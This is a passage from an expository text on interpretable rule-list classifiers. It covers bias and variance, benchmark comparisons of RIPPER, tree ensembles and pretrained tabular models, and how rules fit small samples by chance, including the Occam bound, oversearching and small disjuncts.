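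Numerical features cause a similar problem. Suppose temperature and sunshine both run from 0 to 1, all combinations are equally common, and the answer is "yes" when the two add up to more than 1. The boundary between the classes is a diagonal line, and rules such as "if temperature is above *a* and sunshine is above *b*, then yes" can only follow it in steps. With $k$ rules of this kind, the smallest possible error rate is

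$$\frac{1}{4k+2}.$$

One rule, with both thresholds at 1/3, is wrong in 17% of cases. Two rules are wrong in 10%, and it takes 25 rules to get below 1%.

### When a coarse model makes fewer errors

These calculations assume that the true pattern is known. With few training cases, a model that draws fewer distinctions can be more accurate because it bases each answer on more cases.

Suppose there are five equally common kinds of morning. People play 75% of the time on the first four kinds and 40% of the time on the fifth. The best possible classifier predicts "yes" for the first four kinds and "no" for the fifth, and it is wrong 28% of the time. A coarse model that gives all mornings the same answer does best by always predicting "yes", which is wrong 32% of the time.

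When both models learn from 15 mornings, three of each kind, the coarse model predicts the majority class of all 15. For each kind of morning, the finer model predicts the majority class of that kind's three examples. On average, the coarse model is wrong on 34% of new mornings and the finer model on 36%, because a majority of three is often misleading. With 75 mornings, 15 of each kind, the coarse model's error rate is 32% and the finer model's is 30%. In statistics, bias is the error that comes from an oversimplified model, and variance is the error that comes from the accidents of a particular sample. A short list usually has more bias and less variance than a long one.

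Wrong labels have a similar effect to a small sample. Phua reversed some of the training labels in artificial problems and compared RIPPER with the Neural Rule Inducer (NRI), whose pretraining on artificial tables biases it toward a few short rules. With correct labels, RIPPER's accuracy was 98.4% and NRI's was 92.3%. When 30% of the labels were reversed, RIPPER's accuracy fell to 70.3% and NRI's only to 87.4%. NRI became more accurate than RIPPER when about 15% of the labels were reversed.

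However, a restriction helps only if it suits the data. Expecting short rules wouldn't help much with the tennis player, whose habits depend on a points total.

### Holte's rules and the re-arrest list

Robert Holte's 1993 paper *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* provides the classic evidence that simple rules can be accurate enough. Holte's program, 1R, chooses one feature and predicts the most common class for each of its values. In the weather table, it would choose either outlook or humidity, each of which is right on 10 of the 14 mornings. The outlook rule predicts "no" when it is sunny and "yes" otherwise. For a numerical feature, 1R forms intervals and normally requires at least six training cases of the majority class in each, to avoid basing an interval on one or two cases.

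Holte compared 1R with C4, a program that grows full decision trees, on 16 datasets. On average, 1R's accuracy on new cases was 5.7 percentage points lower. Just over half of that difference came from two datasets: chess endgames, where 1R was right 67.6% of the time and C4 99.2%, and soybean diseases, where 1R was right 81.0% of the time and C4 97.5%. On the other 14, 1R was only 3.1 points behind on average. So a rule using one feature was nearly as accurate as a full tree on most of the datasets researchers were using at the time, but an average can hide a large loss on a single dataset.

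The best-known modern example is the three-rule list that CORELS found for predicting re-arrest within two years. It predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. About 45% of the defendants in the data were re-arrested, so always predicting "no" would be right for about 55%. Both the list and COMPAS are right for about two thirds. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a weighted sum of age and number of prior offences was right for 67% of 7,214 defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

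These results show that COMPAS, despite its long questionnaire, gained no accuracy on these defendants. But re-arrest is hard for every method to predict, so the results don't show that short lists match the best opaque models in general. In a 2026 comparison described below, all six methods, including two strong tree ensembles, did poorly on the re-arrest data.

### RIPPER against other learners

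Recent comparisons seldom include a rule-list learner, but Phua included RIPPER in a comparison on 14 public datasets. Each program learned from only a fifth of the data and classified the rest, which makes the test relevant to small samples. Phua turned every numerical feature into a single yes-or-no feature, above or below the median, so RIPPER couldn't set its own thresholds.

The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column leaves out a dataset on hepatitis, for reasons given below.

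| Method | Kind of model | All 14 | Without hepatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER | rule list | 75.5 | 79.7 |
| NRI | rule set from a pretrained network | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| Neural DNF | rule set trained like a neural network | 81.6 | 82.5 |
| RuleFit | weighted sum of rules | 78.5 | 82.9 |
| Decision tree | tree | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| FIGS | sum of small trees | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| EBM | additive model | 82.7 | 82.8 |
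| XGBoost | opaque tree ensemble | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| LightGBM | opaque tree ensemble | 75.4 | 75.0 |

The averages for RIPPER, RuleFit and LightGBM are misleading. On hepatitis, RIPPER and RuleFit had an accuracy of exactly 20.6% in every round, while LightGBM and XGBoost had exactly 79.4%. These figures add up to 100%, so RIPPER and RuleFit almost certainly predicted the rarer class for every patient. They were trained on only about 31 of the dataset's 155 patients. LightGBM's results don't vary between rounds on eight of the 14 datasets, which suggests that it learned nothing there and always predicted the more common class. These settings evidently didn't suit it, so XGBoost's average is a better measure of tree ensembles.

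When the hepatitis dataset is excluded, RIPPER is 2.8 points behind XGBoost, close to the gap Holte found on most datasets. Results on individual datasets vary much more. RIPPER was nearly 10 points ahead of XGBoost on a car evaluation dataset and was the best of the nine methods on a credit dataset. On a dataset of German loan applicants, it classified 58% correctly, while always predicting the more common class would have classified 70% correctly.

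RIPPER also did worse than that simple baseline on finished tic-tac-toe games, with 56% against 65%. JRip reached 98% on this dataset in Proença and van Leeuwen's test, but a fifth of the games apparently isn't enough for RIPPER to find the eight winning lines, even though they describe the pattern briefly and exactly. Cohen's own results showed signs of a weakness on small datasets, which is much clearer here.

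The rest of the table suggests that the form of the rules matters. RuleFit takes rules from a tree ensemble and adds up their weights, and it has the highest average when the hepatitis dataset is excluded. A reader can inspect each rule but, as with SLIPPER, has to add up the weights of all the rules that apply.

### Compact models and tree ensembles

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared carefully tuned tree ensembles with readable models. The main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case of the target class higher than a randomly chosen case of the other class, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

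For example, suppose we rank the mornings in the weather table by humidity alone, with humid mornings more likely to be "no". Pairing each of the 5 "no" mornings with each of the 9 "yes" mornings gives 45 pairs. The "no" morning is more humid in 24 pairs, and 18 are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is (24 + 9)/45, or 0.73. Ties are common with short lists, since a list of three rules and a default can give at most four different scores. AUC therefore favours models with finely graded scores, even when they make the same yes-or-no decisions as a short list.

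On 24 real datasets, the averages were:

| Method | Kind of model | AUC | Accuracy | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | opaque tree ensemble | 0.909 | 87.9% | 3,051 |
| EBM | additive model | 0.908 | 87.4% | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | opaque tree ensemble | 0.908 | 87.4% | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | weighted rules | 0.900 | 86.6% | 133 |
| IAIML-R | weighted patterns | 0.900 | 86.8% | 140 |
| IAIML-A | weighted patterns and formulas | 0.898 | 86.7% | 134 |

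The last column counts the leaves of the trees, the separate values in the additive model's curves, or the terms in a weighted sum. IAIML, Krishnamoorthy's own method, looks for pairs of features that are informative together and builds patterns of at most two conditions from them. One version also uses formulas, such as the product of two features.

The compact models put about 10% of pairs in the wrong order and LightGBM about 9%, a difference in accuracy of a little over one percentage point. This is a small loss for a model with about a twentieth as many parts, but a weighted sum of 130 patterns is still much more complex than a list of three rules. Nobody could apply the sum from memory, and the result doesn't show how much more accuracy a very short list would lose.

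The opaque models were not always ahead. Krishnamoorthy also created 16 artificial datasets, many of them with features that are informative only in pairs. On one dataset, which had two such pairs hidden among 100 features, IAIML-A had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for XGBoost and 0.87 for LightGBM. Krishnamoorthy designed this dataset to show what IAIML can do, so the result proves only that tree ensembles can miss a short pattern too.

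The results on small real datasets are more relevant. On hepatitis (155 patients), heart disease (303) and diabetes (768), the better of the two IAIML versions beat every other method by 0.005 to 0.010 in AUC. Krishnamoorthy attributes this partly to the lower variance of a compact model. But the advantage is small enough that taking the better of two versions could explain some of it.

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) gives a better idea of how accuracy changes with the number of rules. Its models predict household income, a number rather than a class, from a survey of 4,000 Americans. The measure of accuracy is $R^2$, the share of the variation in income that a model accounts for on new data. A tree with four rules reached 0.28. An ensemble of 500 trees, equivalent to 32,000 rules, reached 0.55. Ten rules taken from the ensemble and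 added together reached 0.50. On a dataset about wind, accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that. In both examples, a dozen or so well-chosen rules recovered most of the accuracy lost by using very few.

### Additive models and other readable classifiers

The strongest evidence that readable models can match opaque ones concerns additive models, which fit one curve per feature. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data in tables. Because they ruled out only a strict trade-off, their conclusion would still be true if readable models were usually slightly less accurate. It also doesn't carry over to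 rule lists, because a short list can't represent the tennis player's points total exactly, as an additive model can.

The study by Billa and colleagues mentioned earlier compared seven readable classifiers on 79 real datasets with two classes. The methods were logistic regression, two kinds of additive model, ordinary decision trees, optimised sparse trees, naive Bayes (which treats features as independent within each class) and nearest neighbours (which predicts from the classes of the most similar training cases). EBM, an additive model, was slightly ahead overall, and naive Bayes was clearly behind. The other five had no stable ranking. The study included neither RIPPER nor any opaque model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable classifier.

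It is hard to choose a readable model in advance. Billa and colleagues described each dataset by its size, its class balance and how much the classes overlap, then trained a random forest to predict from this description how much better one method would do than another. The forest was rarely more accurate than predicting the average difference every time. The one clear pattern was that logistic regression does relatively better, and ordinary trees relatively worse, when a single feature separates the classes well. Otherwise, the only reliable approach is to train several models and compare them.

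They also found that the sparse trees were nearly as accurate as ordinary decision trees and had far fewer branches, but took about 100 times as long to train.

### Networks trained in advance on other tables

People have long recommended simple models for small datasets, because a large network trained on a few hundred cases would mostly learn chance patterns. A new kind of opaque model, the pretrained tabular model, weakens this argument. It is a neural network that has been trained on a very large number of other tables, most of them artificial, to learn how features and classes tend to be related. Given the 14 rows of the weather table together with a new morning, it would return a probability of "yes" without further training.

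*FTFM* (Grabocka, 2026) describes one such network, which compares the new case with every training case, assigns each a weight, and predicts the weighted average of their classes. If "yes" cases received 70% of the weight, the predicted probability of "yes" would be 0.7. A user could list the cases with the most weight, but nobody can follow why one case counted for more than another, because the weights come from a network with 121.6 million adjustable numbers.

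A pretrained network avoids part of the trade-off between bias and variance. A short rule list has low variance because it can express only a few patterns. The network can express many more, but it has learned in training which are common, so it doesn't have to infer everything from the few rows it receives. NRI uses the same idea to produce readable rules, but so far its accuracy is much lower.

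TabPFN was the first of these networks to beat tuned tree ensembles on small datasets, and its successors have improved quickly. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the November 2025 version beat XGBoost run with default settings on every classification dataset tested that had up to 10,000 cases and 500 features. By then researchers had published more than 50 applications in health care and the life sciences, where data are often scarce.

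Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives results for the September 2026 version on TabArena, a public benchmark that rates models with the Elo system used in chess. On the 36 smallest datasets, which have between 500 and 10,000 training cases, TabPFN-3.5 has a rating of 1,796. LightGBM has 1,372 and XGBoost 1,311, even after extensive tuning and averaging several versions of each. The lead over LightGBM corresponds to winning about 92% of contests between the two.

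Elo ratings show how often a method wins, but not by how much. TabArena also estimates how far a method's error would fall if a user could switch to the best method for each dataset. On the small datasets, the figure is 18% for tuned LightGBM and 9% for TabPFN-3.5, which implies that TabPFN-3.5's error is roughly a tenth lower than LightGBM's. In Krishnamoorthy's comparison, LightGBM's error was about a tenth lower than that of the compact models. If both differences held on the same data, a pretrained model would put about 8% of pairs in the wrong order when a compact model put 10% in the wrong order. This is only a rough estimate because the two comparisons used different datasets.

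Pretrained models also lead on still smaller datasets. *Beyond IID* (2026) presents BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets that starts at 100 training cases. Pretrained models did best on datasets with 100 to 1,000 cases and on those with 1,000 to 10,000. Of the 11 methods compared, only a linear model was readable, and neither TabArena's published tables nor BeyondArena includes RIPPER or any other rule learner. So there is no direct measurement of how far a short rule list falls behind a pretrained model on a few hundred cases. But the results show that users can no longer assume an opaque model will overfit just because the sample is small.

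BeyondArena leaves out datasets with fewer than 100 training cases, so it doesn't test samples as small as the weather table or the 31 hepatitis patients. In its tests, the pretrained models of June 2026 did worse than tree ensembles and conventional neural networks when the test cases came from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5 had caught up with the best of these methods by September on datasets of this kind with up to 100,000 rows.

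### Rules for some cases, an opaque model for the rest

A system doesn't have to use the same kind of model for every case. In a mixed system, a few rules decide the cases they cover, and an opaque model decides the rest instead of a default rule. The cost is easy to calculate. If the rules cover a share $C$ of cases, the system's accuracy falls, compared with using the opaque model for everything, by

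$$C \times (a_{\text{opaque}} - a_{\text{rules}}),$$

where $a_{\text{opaque}}$ and $a_{\text{rules}}$ are the accuracies of the two models on the covered cases only. The rules don't have to be good everywhere. They only have to match the opaque model where they apply.

Suppose an opaque model has learned the tennis player's points total and is always right. Two rules, "if it is dry, mild and calm, then yes" and "if it is wet, windy and not mild, then no", cover a quarter of all mornings and are never wrong, so using them loses no accuracy. Without the wind condition, the two rules cover half of all mornings but are wrong on one in eight of those, and the rules and model together are right 94% of the time. A list that decides every morning from the ground, the air and the wind would be right only 81% of the time.

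The five-rule list given earlier is also right 94% of the time, and it covers every morning without an opaque model. It therefore makes sense to check whether adding a few rules would be as accurate as a mixed system before accepting one.

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, the 2023 paper cited earlier, describes two ways to train a mixed system. The first trains the opaque model and then looks for rules that can replace it on some cases with little loss of accuracy. The second learns the rules first and then trains the opaque model to specialize in the cases they don't cover. The paper's program, HybridCORELS, supports both and lets the user set the minimum share of cases that the rules must cover. In its experiments, mixed systems were as accurate as the opaque model alone, and sometimes more accurate, because simple rules can reduce variance on the cases they cover, as with the coarse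 model and 15 mornings. The paper also proves a bound on the error, and this bound can be lowest when the rules cover only some of the cases.

The cases that rules can take over without losing accuracy tend to be the easy ones. In the tennis example, the two rules that are never wrong apply when the ground, the air and the wind all support the same prediction. The opaque model handles the mornings with mixed signs. If a court or hospital divided its cases this way, the people whose cases are least clear would receive the decisions that are hardest to check.

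## How a rule can fit a small sample by chance

The comparisons in the previous section mostly measured accuracy on test cases. Someone with only ten or twenty cases often has to use them all for training, and a rule can fit those cases very well even if no feature is related to the class.

### Twenty coins and ten cases

Suppose a table has ten cases and 20 true-or-false features, and a coin toss decided every entry, including the class of each case. Any rule learned from this table will be right half the time on new cases.

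Take the rule "if feature 1 is true, then yes, otherwise no". It has an even chance of being right on each training case, so the number it gets right behaves like the number of heads in ten tosses:

$$P(\text{at least 8 of 10}) = \frac{\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{45+10+1}{1024} = 0.055.$$

A learner can also reverse the rule to "if feature 1 is true, then no, otherwise yes". The reversed rule is right on at least 8 of the 10 cases whenever the original is right on at most 2, which is as likely as the original being right on at least 8. So the chance that one of the two rules is right on at least 8 cases is 112/1024, or about 0.109.

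The learner has 20 such features and keeps the best. Each one falls short of 80% accuracy on the training cases with probability 0.891. Because the features are independent, all 20 fall short with probability $0.891^{20}$, about 0.10, so the best feature reaches 80% with probability about 0.90.

The next table gives the chance that at least one feature is right on 80% or more of the cases, for larger samples and larger numbers of coin-flip features.

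| Cases | 1 feature | 20 features | 200 features | 2,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.90 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.21 | 0.91 | over 0.999 |
| 40 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Going from 10 to 20 cases cuts the chance that some feature fits the sample by luck from 0.90 to 0.21, but measuring ten times as many features on those 20 cases raises it to 0.91.

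Longer rules have a similar effect to extra features. Twenty features allow 760 pairs of conditions, such as "feature 3 is true and feature 8 is false". Each pair can predict either class, with the other class as the default, which makes 1,520 possible classifiers, compared with 40 that use a single feature. Each of them still has a chance of 56/1024 of being right on at least eight cases and 1/1024 of being right on all ten. On average, then, about 83 classifiers with two conditions reach 80%, against 2.2 with one condition, and 1.5 make no mistakes at all, against 0.04. With three conditions, the average number of perfect classifiers is 18. (Many of these rules cover some of the same cases and tend to be lucky together, so the multiplication used for single features doesn't work here, but averages add up regardless.)

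*Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye and be chosen over a good one. Inviting fewer archers lowers that risk, but also makes it less likely that any of them is good.

### The weather table with shuffled labels

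To see what luck could do with the weather table, keep the 14 mornings as they are and hand out the five "no" and nine "yes" labels at random. There are 2,002 ways to place the five "no" labels. The sunny-and-humid rule covers three rows, and the probability that three given rows all receive "no" is

$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}}{\binom{14}{3}} = \frac{10}{364} = 0.027.$$

The 2.7% chance of a rule being right three times out of three by luck assumes that somebody chose the three rows before seeing the labels. But a learner searches for rows that are all "no", and there are 47 possible rules in the table with one or two conditions (10 with one and 37 with two). The following table sorts them by how many rows they cover. It leaves out two rules that cover no rows and five that cover six or more, which can't be all "no".

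| Rows covered | Rules available | Chance that a given rule is all "no" | Average number all "no", random labels | Number all "no", real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 36% | 1.79 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 11% | 1.65 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 2.7% | 0.30 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.05% | 0.001 | 0 |

The real table contains four perfect "no" rules, and random labels produce 3.8 on average. Two of the four, including the rainy-and-windy rule, cover two rows each, and we would expect about that many such rules if the weather had no influence. The sunny-and-humid rule, which covers three rows, is a little more unusual. Of the 2,002 placements, 555 (28%) produce at least one perfect "no" rule that covers three or more rows.

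The two rules together are better evidence than either one alone, because they account for every "no" in the table. There are 1,129 sets of at most two rules: the empty set, 47 single rules and 1,081 pairs. For 138 of the 2,002 placements, at least one of these sets picks out exactly the five "no" rows. So even if the weather had no influence, there would be about a 7% chance of finding a list this short with no mistakes. The chance would be higher if the learner were also allowed a third rule, a third condition, or a list of "yes" rules with "no" as the default.

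### A bound that counts the candidates

We can turn this kind of counting into a guarantee about new cases. Let $H$ be the set of rule sets the learner could choose, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and let $|H|$ be the number of rule sets in it. Suppose the learner finds a rule set in $H$ that makes no mistakes on $n$ training cases, drawn independently from the same source as the new cases.

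Call a rule set bad if its true error, the share of new cases it would get wrong, is more than $\varepsilon$. A bad rule set is right on a single case with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it is right on all $n$ with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Since $H$ contains at most $|H|$ bad rule sets, the chance that any of them gets through without a mistake is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. If we set this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we find that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

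$$\text{true error} \le \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This is called the Occam bound, after the 1987 paper "Occam's razor" by Anselm Blumer and colleagues. With $|H| = 1{,}129$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 14$, it gives $(7.03 + 3.00)/14 = 0.72$. It therefore guarantees that the perfect weather list is wrong on at most 72% of new mornings. Using $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ without the exponential shortcut lowers this to 51%, which is still worse than the default rule's 36% error in the table. The Occam formula requires a perfect fit on 101 cases to guarantee an error of at most 0.10.

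If someone had written down the same two rules before seeing the table, $|H|$ would be 1, and a perfect fit on the same 14 rows would guarantee an error of at most 21%. The rules and the data are the same in both cases, so the difference in the bound comes entirely from the search.

Because $|H|$ counts everything the learner could have chosen, the length of the printed rule can be misleading. A program that allows up to three rules with up to four conditions each has 487,488 sets to choose from in the weather table, so it needs 161 cases for the 0.10 guarantee even if it prints only two rules. With 1,000 true-or-false features, there are about two trillion sets of at most two rules with at most two conditions each, and the requirement rises to 314 cases. Numerical features also add many candidates. The 139 sonar echoes mentioned earlier have 60 features with up to 139 thresholds each, which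 RIPPER can use in both directions, so there are as many as 16,680 single conditions and over 100 million pairs. The printed rule about bands 12 and 20 doesn't show these alternatives, or what an analyst tried before settling on it, such as other settings, random seeds or features.

The requirement grows slowly because the formula uses only the logarithm of $|H|$. Multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds 2.3 to the numerator, which raises the bound by 0.16 with 14 cases but by only 0.02 with 101.

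The bound is often far too high. It counts each candidate rule as a separate chance to fit the sample by luck, even when two of them make the same predictions. Seldin points out that similar rules tend to fit by luck on the same samples, so the variety of the candidates matters more than their number. A bound of 0.72 means that this argument can't rule out the weather list being wrong on 72% of mornings, not that such an error rate is likely.

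In a variant of the bound, short rules get their advantage from how we weight the candidates. Instead of treating all candidates equally, we can assign each one a share of $\delta$ before seeing the data, as long as the shares add up to no more than 1. For a candidate with share $p$, $\ln(1/p)$ then replaces $\ln|H|$ in the numerator. Giving short rules large shares makes the guarantee better when a short rule fits and worse when only a long rule does. If a code describes a rule in $b$ bits, a natural share is $2^{-b}$, which relates this bound to the description length that RIPPER and CLASSY use. The derivation works for any way of assigning the shares, so it gives no reason to think that short rules are more likely to be correct.

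### Scores that come from a choice

The best candidate's score usually overestimates how good the candidate is, because the candidate came first partly by luck. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. In rule and tree learning, it leads to the wrong choice of feature, overfitting, and worse results from a longer search.

Features with many possible thresholds are more likely to fit a small sample by chance. Suppose there are five "yes" and five "no" cases, and a meaningless true-or-false feature splits them into two groups of five. The learner can predict "yes" for either group, and the better choice is right on at least eight cases with probability 52/252, or 21%. A meaningless numerical feature with ten different values lets the learner choose the threshold as well, and the best rule is right on at least eight cases with probability 90/252, or 36%. A learner that compares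 the raw scores will tend to pick the numerical feature when both are meaningless, and may even pick it over a true-or-false feature with a weak but real effect.

Overfitting happens in a similar way while a rule is growing. At each step, the learner compares all the conditions it could add and adds the best one if it improves the rule's score. A single meaningless condition has a moderate chance of appearing to help, but the best of 40 nearly always will. A learner that stops only when nothing improves the score will therefore keep adding conditions until the rule makes no mistakes on the sample. Pruning on separate cases removes much of this overfitting, but the pruning set can itself be too small to expose a lucky condition, as with the five held-back mornings. The section on testing rules describes another remedy, which is to correct statistically for the number of comparisons.

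### When a longer search finds worse rules

Examining more rules can lead a program to choose worse ones. In *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) found that a more extensive search lowered accuracy on new cases for many of the real datasets they tested. They called this problem oversearching.

On the coin-flip table, a greedy learner that builds a two-condition rule tries 40 single conditions, keeps the best, and then tries 38 ways of extending it, for 78 candidates in all. An exhaustive search tries all 800 rules of one or two conditions, so its best rule never scores worse on the training cases than the greedy learner's. When the features are meaningless, though, a higher score is only luck. The Occam bound is the same for both programs because either could return any of the 800 rules on some data, even though the greedy learner misses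 many of the rules that fit by chance.

Beam search falls between the two, keeping several of the best unfinished rules at each step instead of just one. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed a "layered" search that starts greedily and widens in stages until it meets a stopping criterion. It was often more accurate than greedy search or a moderately wide beam search. They considered this result particularly relevant to methods that skip parts of the search without any risk of missing the best rule. CORELS, which came two decades later, works this way, so it depends on its penalty per rule to limit chance fits.

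In *A heuristic covering algorithm has higher predictive accuracy than learning all rules*, Webb (1996) tested a program that learned every possible rule and used all of them together. Ordinary greedy covering predicted more accurately.

Later work showed that the effect depends on how the program scores its rules. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones had used a single scoring formula and no truly exhaustive search. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) tried nine formulas on 22 datasets with categorical features, with searches ranging from greedy to exhaustive. Their learner did no pruning afterwards, so pruning could not hide the effect of the search. They measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation.

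A longer search improved accuracy with some formulas, including plain precision, and reduced it with more complex ones. With the Laplace formula, $(p+1)/(p+n+2)$, which JRip uses in pruning, accuracy went up and down without a clear trend. As search increased, average accuracy changed only modestly, rising by less than two percentage points with the odds ratio and falling by little more than one with the relative cost measure. The choice of formula mattered more than the amount of search, since accuracy stayed below 79% with the odds ratio and never fell below 80% with the relative cost measure.

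The m-estimate discounts rules that cover few cases. It is $(p + mq)/(p+n+m)$, where $p$ and $n$ are the numbers of cases a rule covers correctly and incorrectly, and $q$ is the share of the target class in the whole table. This scores each rule as if it had already covered $m$ cases with that same share of the target class. Janssen and Fürnkranz set $m$ to about 22.5. The sunny-and-humid rule, with three right and none wrong, then scores only 0.43, compared with 0.36 for an average rule. "Humidity is high", with four right and three wrong, scores nearly as much, 0.41, although its precision is only 57%.

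Janssen and Fürnkranz concluded that the usual formulas estimate both whether an unfinished rule could become a good one and how well a finished rule will predict. A greedy search needs the first estimate, while an exhaustive search needs only the second. For example, "humidity is high" is a poor rule but a good start, so a formula that rates it highly is helpful during a greedy search but unhelpful for choosing the final rule. Formulas that worked well in a greedy search generally gained nothing from a longer search. Janssen and Fürnkranz called for a separate formula for each estimate, and experiments by Valmarska, Lavrač and colleagues (2017) confirmed that using two formulas helps.

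In another experiment, Janssen and Fürnkranz allowed only one rule per class plus a default. Exhaustive search then improved accuracy with eight of the nine formulas. With precision as the formula, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.6%, but the rules also grew longer, from 6.8 conditions in total to 9.6. A longer search can therefore find better rules as well as rules that fit the sample by chance, and it may be more useful to someone who wants a very short list.

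### Rules that cover few cases

In the weather table, a given rule that covers two rows is four times as likely to cover only "no" rows by chance as one that covers three, and there are more two-row rules to choose from. We should therefore expect rules that cover few rows to do worse on new cases. Holte, Acker and Porter (1989) drew attention to this pattern in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*. A disjunct is one rule in a set, or one path through a decision tree, and it is small if it covers few training cases.

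In *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, Weiss measured how errors vary with the size of a rule or decision tree path, meaning the number of training cases it classifies correctly. The study used RIPPER and C4.5, Quinlan's decision tree program, on 30 datasets. On a dataset about voting records, paths of size four or less in an unpruned tree produced 73% of its test errors but only 5% of its correct answers.

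Weiss compared datasets using a measure called error concentration. It is 1 if the smallest rules make all the errors, 0 if errors are spread evenly over rules of all sizes, and −1 if the largest rules make all of them. Without pruning, it averaged 0.445 for RIPPER and 0.471 for C4.5, and it was positive for nearly every dataset. Among RIPPER's rules for a thyroid disease, the smallest together gave a tenth of the correct answers but made 96% of the errors.

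Pruning reduces the problem, particularly in RIPPER, whose error concentration fell from 0.445 to 0.206 and whose average error rate fell from 19.0% to 16.9%. C4.5's error rate fell only from 18.4% to 17.5%. Weiss calculated that it would have fallen to 15.2% if the smallest paths, those covering a tenth of the training cases, had been as accurate as the others, so pruning achieved less than a third of that improvement.

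Deleting a small rule leaves its cases to be classified by another rule, usually a larger one, which becomes less accurate as a result. This matters to anyone who plans to act only on the most reliable rules, such as a company choosing which customers to write to. When Weiss kept only the largest paths, enough to cover half of the training cases, pruned C4.5 trees were wrong on 12.9% of the test cases they classified and unpruned trees on 11.4%.

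On a small dataset, however, even the largest rules make a good share of the errors, so distrusting only the smallest rules would miss many errors. Weiss trained C4.5 on a tenth of each of 30 datasets and then on nine tenths. For 27 of them, errors were more concentrated in the small paths after training on more data, because the large paths had become much more accurate. On soybean diseases, the error rate fell from 31.9% to 9.1% while error concentration rose from 0.48 to 0.74.

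A rule that covers few cases can also be correct. For example, a rule that describes a rare disease will cover few patients in any sample of ordinary size. Coverage alone can't distinguish such a rule from one that fits by chance. Weiss reports that attempts to build learning algorithms that handle these low-coverage rules better have brought marginal improvements at best.

### The shortest tree that fits

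If several models fit the data perfectly, it seems natural to trust the shortest. Murphy and Pazzani (1994) tested this in *Exploring the Decision Forest* by building every decision tree that fits a small sample. They used a parallel supercomputer because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with their size.

The main test problem has five true-or-false features, which give 32 possible cases. A case belongs to the class if *X*, *Y* and *Z* are all true, or if *A* and *B* are both true. A decision tree needs at least eight questions to classify every case correctly. Each of 100 trials used 20 random cases for training and the other 12 for testing. The labels contained no errors, and every tree in the comparison classified all 20 training cases correctly.

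On average, 377 trees with eight questions fitted the sample, and about 18 of them were right on all 32 cases. Roughly 5,100 trees with 13 questions fitted it, and 67 of those were right on all 32. Between seven and 16 questions, larger trees made more errors on average, as most people would expect. But trees with five questions were more accurate than those with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than those with six.

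No tree with fewer than eight questions classifies all 32 cases in this problem correctly. Such a tree can fit a sample only if the cases it gets wrong happen to be missing. Murphy and Pazzani showed this most clearly by training on 31 of the 32 cases, where any tree with fewer than eight questions that fits all 31 must be wrong on the last one. The pattern did not change when they excluded unrepresentative samples, such as those with unusually few cases in the class.

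They then used 1,000 trials to study how a learner might choose among trees that fit the sample. When two fitting trees of different sizes were picked at random, the smaller was more likely to be the more accurate. The smallest fitting tree also tended to be more accurate than trees that were any fixed number of questions larger. Yet when the smallest tree had six questions, which happened in 211 trials, a random fitting tree with eight questions was more accurate with probability 0.56 and equally accurate with probability 0.21. A learner can't use this exception without knowing roughly how complicated the true pattern is.

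For simpler patterns, such as "*A* and *B*", the smallest trees were the most accurate. On a small real dataset about landing the space shuttle, error grew steadily with tree size, but on another about prescribing contact lenses, the smallest trees were not always the best.

These findings don't contradict the Occam bound. If a learner finds a perfect fit within a small set of candidates, and the sample is large enough, the bound guarantees that the chosen candidate will probably be accurate on new cases. It doesn't imply that this candidate is better than a longer one that also fits. Murphy and Pazzani suggest reading Occam's razor as a claim about which patterns we are likely to meet, and they still recommend preferring simple models when nothing else is known. Their problems were tiny and had no wrong labels. With wrong labels, a longer tree could also have fitted the errors.

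### Lucky networks and lucky sentences

Opaque models are also chosen from many candidates, so they too can fit a small sample by chance. We can't count the candidates for a neural network, because its weights can take any value. Theorists instead measure how varied its possible answers are with the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of cases that a kind of model can label in every possible way. A perfect fit to that many cases may be no evidence of a real pattern, since the model could have fitted any other labels equally well.

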